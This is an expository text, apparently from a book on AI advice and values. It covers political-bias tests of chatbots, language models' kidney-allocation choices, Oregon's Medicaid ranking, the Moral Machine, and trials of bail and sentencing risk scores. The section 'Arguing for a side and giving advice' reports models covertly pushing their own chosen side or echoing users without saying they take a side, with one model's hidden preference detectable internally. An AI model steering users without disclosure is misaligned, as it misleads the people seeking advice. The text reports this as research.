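AI developers use similar tests to see whether their chatbots treat opposing political views equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for help with the same task from opposing sides, such as defending Democratic and then Republican health policy. A Claude model checks whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. In November 2025 the scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Newer models have since succeeded these.

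OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with each topic approached from five angles, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A GPT-5 model then grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent better than their predecessors, and that angry liberal questions biased answers more than angry conservative ones did. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That estimate offers limited reassurance, because most conversations with ChatGPT are not about politics.

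Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. The two models disagreed partly over what counts as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

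People also disagree about whether a refusal is a fault or a way of being neutral. OpenAI marks a model down for refusing without good reason, and Anthropic reports refusals separately. Fisher and colleagues include refusal among eight ways to approximate political neutrality, and rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the control it gives users.

| Technique | What happens | What it gives up |
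|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It offers a related fact instead | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It answers and labels the answer's slant | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers in the same way whatever it knows about the user | User control |
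| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares his or her views | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's overall slant | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | The public can choose among models with different slants | Safety, clarity |

None of the techniques does well on all five criteria. Uniform neutrality comes closest, and a tester can check it with a swap test that changes only the information the model has about the user.

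Every test of balance also depends on which sides the tester compares. Anthropic's test concentrates on current American politics. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically while ignoring anyone who thinks both parties are wrong about health care. Answers that seem balanced in the United States may also seem lopsided in Sweden. OpenAI has to choose a midpoint as well. Its neutral question about family values is "Are young moms happy?", which some readers will not find neutral. Two sides also don't always deserve equally strong answers, since the evidence for one may be much weaker.

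### Arguing for a side and giving advice

A model that argues well for either side may still favour one of them when someone asks for help with a decision. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six models for this on 220 contested questions, ranging from student debt to whether to stand up as soon as a plane lands. They first made each model choose a side. In new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, to discuss the question as somebody else's problem, or to advise a user who faced the decision. In the last two cases, the user mentioned leaning towards one side.

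Two other models scored every answer from −4 to +4, where a positive score means that the answer supports the side the model had chosen. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the score when the user leans towards that side and *s*<sub>2</sub> the score when the user leans away from it. Then

- the influence of the model's own choice is *m* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>) / 2;
- the influence of the user's view is *d* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>) / 2.

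A model that always agrees with the user scores +4 and −4, so *m* is 0 and *d* is 4. A model that always supports its own choice scores +4 both times, so *m* is 4 and *d* is 0. For requests to argue a side, *s*<sub>1</sub> is the score when the researchers assign the model its own side, and *s*<sub>2</sub> is the score when they assign it the opposite side.

When asked to argue for a side, all six models did so almost perfectly, with an average *d* of 3.87 and an *m* close to 0. They would have done well on a test like Anthropic's. They differed when the user wanted help with a decision. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user's view, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy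 questions and Sonnet on only 4 per cent.

The models rarely told users that they were taking a side. When they discussed a decision as somebody else's problem, they gave one-sided criticism of the user's view 46 per cent of the time if it conflicted with the side they had chosen, and 16 per cent if it matched. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model presented no view as its own. Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three of the models. Ministral almost always agreed with users about policy, yet a simple statistical method could detect from its internal activity which side it had chosen with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 53 per cent for a baseline guess. By altering the models' internal activity, they reversed the advice of two of the three.

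A model can pass a swap test and still apply one contestable ranking to everyone. For example, a model with an *m* of 4 and a *d* of 0 gives every user the same recommendation, whatever the user thinks, and so meets the definition of uniform neutrality. A model with an *m* of 0 and a *d* of 4 imposes no ranking of its own, but it fails the test every time because users with the same problem and opposing opinions get opposite advice. To decide which model is fairer, a tester has to decide whether a user's opinion should change the advice, just as she has to decide whether a patient's age should.

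## Surveys of public values, and how models' rankings compare with them

A swap test can show that a patient's age changes a system's advice, but not how much difference age should make. Facts and impartiality don't settle that either, so some designers ask the public. Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues (2020) argue in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* that because donors get nothing in return, a rule the public thinks unfair could reduce the supply of organs. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, add that the public pays for public hospitals, which gives people some right to have their values represented there.

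Researchers use surveys to build rankings, and also to check the rankings that language models already apply.

### From answers to weights

The easiest format is a rating scale, on which people place a health problem between 0 (as bad as death) and 100 (good health). *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, part of a 1992 report by the U.S. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes several alternatives that make people give something up. In a *time trade-off*, they say how many years of life they would sacrifice to be healthier. Someone who thinks that 8 years in good health are as good as 10 years on dialysis gives a year on dialysis a weight of 0.8. In a *standard gamble*, they choose between living with a condition and taking a gamble, such as an operation that might cure or kill them. The two formats can give different answers, as in the dispute over Harsanyi's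 utilities.

Researchers usually study how people choose between patients by presenting the patients in pairs. Suppose that, when two patients are otherwise alike, 80 per cent of people choose a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, and 70 per cent choose a light drinker over a heavy one. The odds are 4 to 1 for youth and 7 to 3 for light drinking. In a common statistical model, these odds multiply. If the younger patient is the heavy drinker, the odds in her favour are 4 × 3/7, or 12 to 7, so about 63 per cent of people should choose her. If far fewer do, the two attributes interact, and one fixed weight for each is not enough to predict people's choices. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect many interactions like this. For example, having five children may count in a patient's favour, but not if a court has convicted him of child abuse.

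Focus groups and longer deliberations give people time to hear other views and change their minds. They reveal people's reasons better than questionnaires do, but involve too few people to produce reliable weights.

### Oregon's list

In the early 1990s, Oregon tried to rank medical treatments using public values. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans, then covered only Oregonians with incomes below 58 per cent of the federal poverty level. The state wanted to cover everyone below the poverty level and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank pairs of conditions and treatments, and the state would pay for as many as it could afford, starting from the top.

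*Priority setting in health care* reports eleven public hearings and forty-seven town meetings before the first ranking. Ian Timm, whose group ran community meetings, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Oregonians "valued quality of life more than length of life". In 1,001 completed telephone interviews, people called at random also rated six kinds of limited functioning and 23 symptoms.

The commission adapted a scale that researchers in San Diego had developed. The scale starts at 1, for perfect health, and subtracts a weight for each problem. With the San Diego weights, someone who has a bad cough (0.257), spends most of the day in bed (0.077) and can care for himself but not work (0.061) scores 1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605. A year in that state counts as about 0.6 of a healthy year. A treatment's benefit is the number of healthy years it adds, and the commission's first draft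 ranked treatments by their cost per healthy year added.

That draft ranked capping a tooth above operating on an inflamed appendix. In an invented example, a $50 cap adds a tenth of a healthy year in each of the next five years, so it costs $100 per healthy year. A $6,000 operation that adds 48 healthy years costs $125 per healthy year, so it ranks below the cap. Most people think saving a life matters more than fixing teeth, however little the dental work costs. The telephone interviewers had asked people how bad various symptoms were, but not whether the state should rank treatments by cost per healthy year.

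After a public outcry, the commission dropped this method. Instead, the commission sorted treatments into broad categories, starting with those that prevent death and lead to full recovery, and then moved individual treatments by hand.

In August 1992 the federal Department of Health and Human Services refused to approve the plan. Terdal (2024) reprints the decision in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. The department found that the list rested in large part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less, which conflicted with the new Americans with Disabilities Act. It argued that people without a disability underestimate how good life with one can be. Oregon's own commission had reported that people who had experienced a health problem rated it as less severe than others did.

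Federal officials disagreed about how much the survey had mattered. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that the estimates of benefit had little influence on the final order. The department pointed to Oregon's analysis, in which replacing every survey value with 0.5 moved more than 120 of about 700 services by at least 30 places, and one of them by 161. These findings are compatible, since most services could stay roughly in place while some moved a long way. Even if the average change was small, patients could lose coverage for a treatment that fell below the cut-off.

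The department approved a revised plan in 1993. Since 2008, the list has put more emphasis on prevention and managing chronic disease, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013). The argument about disability continued, and in 2024 a committee of the Oregon House backed a bill to ban quality-adjusted life years from the ranking.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, describes the largest survey of this kind. Visitors to the team's website chose, from two options, whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The cases varied details such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions.

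Most visitors chose to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied between countries. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included many in East Asia, and people in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The visitors were mostly young, educated men, so even the results for a single country may not represent its population. In 2017, a German government commission decided that cars must not choose between people by age or any other personal feature, which rules out favoring the young, one of the most popular preferences in the survey.

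### Age and benefit in organ allocation

People find these choices harder when they have to discuss them. In late 2018 Oedingen and colleagues held six focus groups with 31 people at Hannover Medical School in Germany. Every group wanted to help the most urgent patients and also to get the most benefit from each organ. Some participants saw that these aims can conflict, but no group could agree on how to weigh them. When the researchers described particular patients, people asked for more information, turned to criteria they had earlier called irrelevant, or refused to decide. Some participants with no experience of transplants suggested rolling dice.

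Participants mostly did not want age to count in itself. They accepted it as a sign of how long a patient would benefit, and some also thought that children and teenagers should come first because they have lived fewer years. These two reasons can conflict. A 20-year-old who would gain only two years from a transplant has a weak claim based on benefit but a strong one based on how few years she has lived.

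Moorlock, Neuberger and colleagues interviewed British liver patients and transplant staff for *An Empirically Informed Analysis of the Ethical Issues Surrounding Split Liver Transplantation* (2016). Most of the patients thought children should get some priority, and many participants extended this to younger adults. One patient who had received a liver at 60 said a child's life would have been the priority. Most of the patients were middle-aged or older, so they were not just favouring people like themselves, although some had less to lose because they had already had their transplants. The Transplant Benefit Score, introduced in 2018, gives much higher scores to older patients. There were too few interviews to show what the British public wants, but the participants' views match what a patient group told the scheme's designers in 2015.

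### Correcting people's answers

Survey answers can rest on mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose building an AI that predicts what people would say without them, using kidney transplants as a test case:

1. Ask the public and medical staff which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Clarify the list, add facts that philosophers consider relevant, and have new participants check it.
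3. Present pairs of patients in which these facts conflict, with the option of flipping a coin.
4. Train a model to predict each participant's choices.
5. Adjust its predictions for ignorance, confusion and bias.

In early surveys, most people agreed that urgency, waiting time, age and the chance of success should count, and that race, sex, religion and wealth should not. Respondents were divided over whether criminal records, mental health and dependants should count.

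The last step develops an idea from Justice Thurgood Marshall of the U.S. Supreme Court, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers would correct for ignorance by giving some participants more information than others and measuring how their choices change. They could look for confusion by describing patients with three facts and then with nine, and checking whether people give one fact much more weight when there are nine. They would reduce bias by hiding facts such as race, then check whether race still affects the results through something else, such as a postcode.

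Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to help doctors rather than replace them. A surgeon woken at night could compare her first choice with a prediction of what she would choose if she were rested and well informed. If the two differed, she would have reason to reconsider. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat such a prediction as evidence about what is right, but accept that even ideal observers might be wrong.

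The method works best for factual mistakes. Some people in the Hannover groups wanted to give drinkers lower priority because they expected them to die sooner after a transplant, but Oedingen and colleagues say that survival rates are now very similar. Researchers could tell people this and ask again. It is harder to decide whether some other influences are errors. A participant who gives the kidney to a mother after reading about her children may have been carried away by emotion or may have noticed something important. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion can be hard to tell apart from sensitivity to context. People may also still disagree after their factual mistakes are corrected, as Brandt thought ideal observers might.

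### Which patient a language model chooses

A language model may already have a ranking that nobody chose deliberately. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, looked for one by giving nine models the same cases that people had judged in three earlier studies. Every case had two patients and one kidney. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, included GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-3.5-Haiku and DeepSeek-R1.

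The first set had 14 cases, which described patients by age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependants. In nine cases the patients differed in only one respect, and in the other five the attributes conflicted. The researchers ran each model on this set 60 times. The second set combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (healthy and with skin cancer in remission) to make eight kinds of patient. In an earlier study, 289 people had judged the 28 possible pairs. The third set came from a study of 150 people and included both easy cases and cases designed to divide opinion.

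| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patients differ only in age | Favoured the younger | Mostly the same |
| Patients differ only in drinking | Favoured the lighter drinker | Mostly the same |
| Patients differ only in dependants | Favoured the one with more | Mixed; Claude-3.5-Haiku favoured the one with fewer |
| Age conflicts with drinking | Usually gave age more weight | Many gave drinking more weight |
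| One patient is better off in every respect | Over 90% typically agreed | Agreed with people |
| Cases designed to divide opinion | Gave more weight to waiting time and obesity | Gave more weight to years gained and working hours after the transplant |
| A coin flip is allowed | Often flipped | Rarely flipped |

The models mostly agreed with people on whether an attribute should count for or against a patient, but not on how much it should count. Several decided by one attribute alone. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini-2.0-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B always chose the lighter drinker. People generally put age first too, but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had been seriously ill. Testing one attribute at a time would have missed most of these differences.

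The models' answers also varied much less. In the first set, about 17 per cent of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of each model's. This does not show that the models were overconfident, because the variation among people comes from disagreement between them, and one person with firm views might also answer the same way every time. Dickerson and colleagues fairly reply that hospitals would put the same question to a single model repeatedly. Surgeons with different views would make different choices, but if they all followed one model, the same kind of patient would lose every time.

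The coin-flip test is better evidence about indecision. Even when the researchers replaced "flip a coin" with options such as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", the models rarely used them. It is less clear whether they should. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may flip coins because they do not want to be responsible for the choice. If so, a model that copied their rate of coin flips would copy their reluctance to take responsibility as well as their wisdom. A doctor would probably learn more from a model that named a patient and warned that many reasonable people would choose the other.

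The researchers then tried to bring four smaller open models closer to people's choices. They had 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained the models on 30 decisions per person (3,960 in all) and tested them on the other 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58 per cent of the choices before training and 77 per cent afterwards. A decision tree, a much simpler statistical method, did slightly better at 78 per cent. When coin flips were allowed, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 45 to 66 per cent. The trained models did start to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped.

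### What models say they value, and what they advise

Other researchers measure models' values with psychological tests. Many rely on moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which sorts people's moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans.

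Most models judged cruelty, unfairness and threats to liberty more harshly than the average American did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly. The gap was widest for loyalty, in scenes such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models differed more from the average American. The average is a doubtful target, because American liberals and conservatives weigh these kinds of wrongdoing differently, and a model that matched the average might match neither group.

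A model's ratings may not predict its advice either. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models a standard questionnaire on moral foundations, then asked them for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. Models that scored higher on a value were at best slightly more likely to give advice that supported it. For sexism and racism, models with better test scores tended to behave worse in practical tasks. Many models also gave different answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism test. Kirgis used concrete scenes, which may predict advice better than abstract statements do, but this would have to be checked.

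*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four low-cost models' replies to 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships with comments that users had voted up. The models often recognised the same problems as the commenters, but told people what to do much less often. In 153 cases, many involving abuse or threats to safety, at least 70 per cent of the comments leaned towards leaving the relationship. The models recommended leaving in these cases about half as often as the top commenters did.

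The models seemed too decisive about kidneys and too hesitant about relationships, probably in part because Dickerson and colleagues required a choice in a fixed format, while van Nuenen supplied only the post. Van Nuenen does not treat the forum as a standard of good advice, since its voters reward bluntness and its users may underestimate how hard it is to leave a partner when you have no money and nowhere to go. Still, a model that recognises abuse and then suggests better communication could leave a person in danger.

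### Grading the reasoning instead of the answer

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on models' moral competence and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, often from crowd workers or experts. Only 10 assessed whether a judgment fell within a reasonable range. Snoswell and colleagues argue that most complex moral questions have no single answer to measure against. They would prefer tests of whether a model gives good reasons, treats similar cases alike and avoids unreasonable conclusions.

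MoReBench is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas from 2025. Philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and another model checks how many of them an answer includes. Leading models scored only about 70 per cent. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, instead had models write the lists themselves. The lists by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 88 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, compared with 68 and 71 per cent for their ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality better than the original scores suggest.

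Their result is good evidence that models can identify relevant considerations, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them, because a long list can include age, waiting time and dependants without showing which matters most. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81 per cent of the points when it wrote lists, so identifying considerations may be fairly easy.

### Matching a chosen decision maker

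The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, is exploring another approach in a programme called In the Moment. Researchers try to match a system to a particular decision maker instead of looking for values that everyone shares. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which the programme supported, applies the idea to choosing health insurance.

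Researchers have tested similar methods on medical triage. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents cases whose possible answers reflect different attributes of a decision maker, such as aversion to risk. The researchers set an attribute to high or low and count how often a model chooses the matching answer. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses six attributes, each set to high or low, which gives twelve settings. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a system has to choose whether to first treat a thief or a person who tried to stop him. When the researchers set "moral desert" to high, the system changed its decision and chose the person who had tried to stop the thief, because that person had more "moral merit".

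These tests measure how well a system follows a setting, so a system could score perfectly while following a bad one. Some settings may conflict with a medic's duties. The First Geneva Convention, for example, lets medics prioritize wounded soldiers only for urgent medical reasons, so a medic who sorted them by merit would break it.

### Whether the preferred ranking is the right one

The fact that most people prefer a ranking does not by itself show that the ranking is right. Their judgments could be evidence of what is right, though. This is more plausible when people know the facts and have thought about the question, which supports the kind of correction that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose. But suppose people learn that drinkers do just as well after a transplant and still put them last, because they think drinkers deserve less. Another survey could measure how common that view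 is, but not whether it is right. Oregon's list covered liver transplants for most patients with cirrhosis but not for those whose cirrhosis came from alcohol. The federal government found no medical reason for the difference and objected to it as discrimination against people with a disability, regardless of what Oregonians thought of drinkers.

A defender of surveys could argue instead that the public is entitled to decide, even if it decides badly. That is a good argument for letting voters influence how a hospital spends their money. But a hospital should ignore race even if most survey respondents want it to count. The designer also has to combine conflicting answers, and Arrow's theorem applies to survey respondents as much as to ideal advisers.

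Whoever runs a survey must also decide whose answers to collect. At Oregon's public meetings, 56 per cent of participants worked in health care and fewer than 10 per cent were poor, although the plan was for poor people. Oedingen and colleagues left out transplant patients because their interests differ from the public's. That makes sense for a study of public opinion, but it excludes the people who know most about waiting for an organ.

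The choice of whose values to use matters most for disability. *Moving to Personalized Medicine Requires Personalized Health Plans* reports that the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, wants Medicare and Medicaid to stop using quality-adjusted life years, partly because they give less value to extending disabled people's lives. According to *Expensive care?*, health economists argue for using the general public's ratings of life with a disability, while some ethicists would use disabled people's own ratings.

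Using disabled people's ratings of their health instead of the public's would have both benefits and drawbacks for disabled people. Suppose a healthy year counts as 1, and the public gives a year with paralysis a weight of 0.6 while paralysed people give it 0.9. Extending a paralysed patient's life by ten years then counts as 6 healthy years on the public's ratings and 9 on the patients'. But curing someone's paralysis for ten years counts as 4 healthy years on the public's ratings and only 1 on the patients'. Using the patients' ratings therefore gives more priority to saving paralysed people's lives and less to treating their paralysis.

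## Trials with people: what advice does to the decisions of judges, clinicians and users

Even if everyone agreed on whose values an advisory system should follow, a judge, doctor or user would still decide how to act on its advice. Suppose a court's risk score is perfectly calibrated for two groups and recommends detaining 100 people in each. If judges override it for 40 people in one group and 10 in the other, they detain 60 people from the first and 90 from the second, a difference that an audit of the score alone would miss.

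Researchers measure the effect of advice by comparing the decisions people make with and without it, ideally after assigning cases at random. Such a trial can show that a risk score makes judges demand bail more often. To judge whether that change is an improvement, researchers need a standard from outside the trial, such as how many unnecessary demands for bail are acceptable to prevent one crime.

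### A bail score in Dane County

In 2017 Dane County, Wisconsin, began a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, partly out of concern about racial disparities in its courts. The assessment uses an arrested person's age and criminal record, but not sex or race. It rates the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence. A formula that reflects the county's policies and values then turns these ratings into a recommendation either to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail first.

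The commissioner who decides on bail received the assessment only if the case number was even. The county assigned cases this way until the end of 2019, and researchers followed the cases for two years. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. The table shows decisions about people with a rating of 5 for new crime.

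| | With the assessment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 45% | 58% |
| Bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher bail | 25% | 23% |

But Danser and colleagues found no significant difference in new crimes, violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Among everyone in the trial, 28 per cent of those whose commissioner saw the assessment committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 per cent of the others.

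They offer two tentative explanations. The ratings did not separate people well, since those with high ratings for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low ones. Bail also seemed to have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would behave badly if released on a signature but not if they had to pay bail. If that is right, even perfect ratings could not have helped much.

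### Judging the commissioners' mistakes

When a commissioner demands bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved without it, so researchers cannot directly count every mistake to see whether the assessment led to fewer. Random assignment partly solves this problem because about the same number of people in each half of the trial would offend if released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half has 1,000 people and commissioners release 700 of them on a signature. Without the score, 200 of those released commit a crime, and with it 180 do. The commissioners who saw the score must therefore have demanded bail from about 20 more of the people who would have offended. They also released 520 people who stayed out of trouble instead of 500, so they demanded bail unnecessarily from about 20 fewer.

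*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to interim data on 1,891 people, about 40 per cent of the cases in the Dane County trial. Seeing the assessment did not significantly change how often the commissioners made either kind of mistake. Their decisions differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when they could not see it and in 25 per cent when they could. In most of the cases where they differed, the formula recommended bail and the commissioner chose a signature bond.

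Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had always followed the formula. More people would have had to pay bail unnecessarily. Whether that makes the formula worse than the commissioners depends on how bad an unnecessary demand for bail is compared with a mistaken release. The commissioners were clearly better if an unnecessary demand is at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that leads to a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as one that leads to a violent crime. Many people would say that a violent crime is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail, and for them the data do not show which is better. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and never found the formula clearly better. They also tested Llama 3, a language model that is now outdated, on the same facts about each person, and it too was harsher than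 the commissioners.

### Effects by sex, race and age

The same interim data suggest that auditing a score by itself is not enough. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compared men and women who, by its estimates, would have behaved the same way after the same bail decision. Commissioners were already more likely to demand bail from the men. When they saw the assessment, they seemed to become more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter with risky men, widening the gap. The formula does not use sex, so an auditor who checked its inputs would not have predicted this.

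The evidence is suggestive at best, because the data included only 400 women and the effects were small. Imai and colleagues also warn that other differences between the men and women could explain the result. The assessment seemed to make decisions harsher for people aged 29 to 35 and more lenient for those over 45. Imai and colleagues found no significant effect on the gap between white and non-white men, which agrees with the final results on race.

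Other courts may respond differently. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges make the first release decision from written files, without a hearing. A judge who never sees the defendant has less information of her own and might rely more on a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigns some of the Dane County cases to simulated judges with various biases, to see how much those biases would change the estimated effect. A county that adopts a score because of a trial elsewhere is assuming that its judges resemble the ones in that trial.

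### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Judges in Virginia have had risk scores at sentencing since the early 2000s. The state had lengthened sentences for violent crime and wanted to free up prison beds by keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Its sentencing commission built a score to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years, using factors such as age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. For offenders below a cutoff, set to select the lowest-risk quarter, the form given to the judge recommended an alternative punishment, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

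*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) uses two good substitutes for a randomised trial. One compares offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it, who are almost the same except that only the first group gets the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, although judges followed it less than half the time.

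Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible offenders before and after the score was introduced, using ineligible offenders to account for other changes. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, which left the total amount of incarceration about the same. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges lock up the right people. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

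Age explains at least part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young offenders less to blame. The table shows how sentences for young offenders changed relative to those for older ones, and how they would have changed if judges had always followed the recommendations.

| | Actual change | Simulated change with full compliance |
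|---|---|---|
| Chance of going to jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

The score made things worse for the young, but judges prevented most of the harm by overriding it. A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score has made a mistake if the only goal is to prevent crime. But if punishment should also depend on blame, she may know the risk and have decided that it matters less than his age. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier researchers overestimated how often judges predict badly because they counted decisions like this one as errors. They cite a 2018 simulation in which an algorithm decided who stayed in jail before trial and cut crime by up to 24 per cent without jailing more people. Part of that gain might come from detaining young people whom judges had deliberately released.

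In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the score would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young defendants. A legislature could reasonably accept or reject that trade-off.

Some overrides don't deserve this defence. Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for black defendants relative to white ones. In the courts where judges responded most to the score, the disparities grew. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with a white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same high score. In the data, this looks much like leniency to the young, because in both cases judges consistently depart from the score in one group's favour. People call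 leniency to the young mercy rather than discrimination because they think youth, unlike race, can reduce blame.

Judges may also have had the less admirable goal of avoiding blame. Virginia introduced another score for sex offenders, which could only authorise longer sentences. Offenders just above a cutoff did get sentences 34 per cent longer than those just below it, yet overall sentences for rape fell. One possible explanation is that a low score protected judges politically by letting them share the blame if a leniently sentenced offender reoffended. Many told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. Such protection could make judges more lenient even if they learned nothing about the offender from the score.

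### Clinicians and faulty advice

Doctors can override advice as well, but experiments suggest that they often fail to notice when they should. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

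The researchers had invented both the product and its mistakes, and a real system that was wrong this often might soon lose its users' trust. But in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a more recent set of experiments, physicians struggled to learn from results that contradicted an AI system. They saw how the system classified patients, decided whether to give a treatment, and then saw how the patients did. They lacked much of what a doctor would normally know, such as the patient's history. They were also not told whether anyone had tested the system, and many probably assumed that someone had.

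These experiments concern factual errors, which a careful doctor could in principle discover. A slant towards some values is harder to discover by checking outcomes. A surgeon who follows up her patients might find that a five-year liver score was right every time, but she wouldn't learn from those results that it leaves out the sixth year. She could learn that from a description of the score.

Researchers could adapt an existing design to measure how much slanted advice affects patients. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes an experiment with 50 American physicians. Each watched a video of an actor with chest pain, either a white man or a black woman, and proposed a plan before and after receiving AI advice. The experiment did not use deliberately slanted advice, but repeating it with a model that rates women's cases as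 less urgent, as some triage models do, could show how much of the slant doctors pass on rather than correct.

### Conversations with a moral outlook

Moral questions often have no later result to learn from. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's moral outlook spreads to the people who talk to it in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They made two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. One argued from rules, such as never deliberately harming an innocent person, while the other was utilitarian and argued from total well-being.

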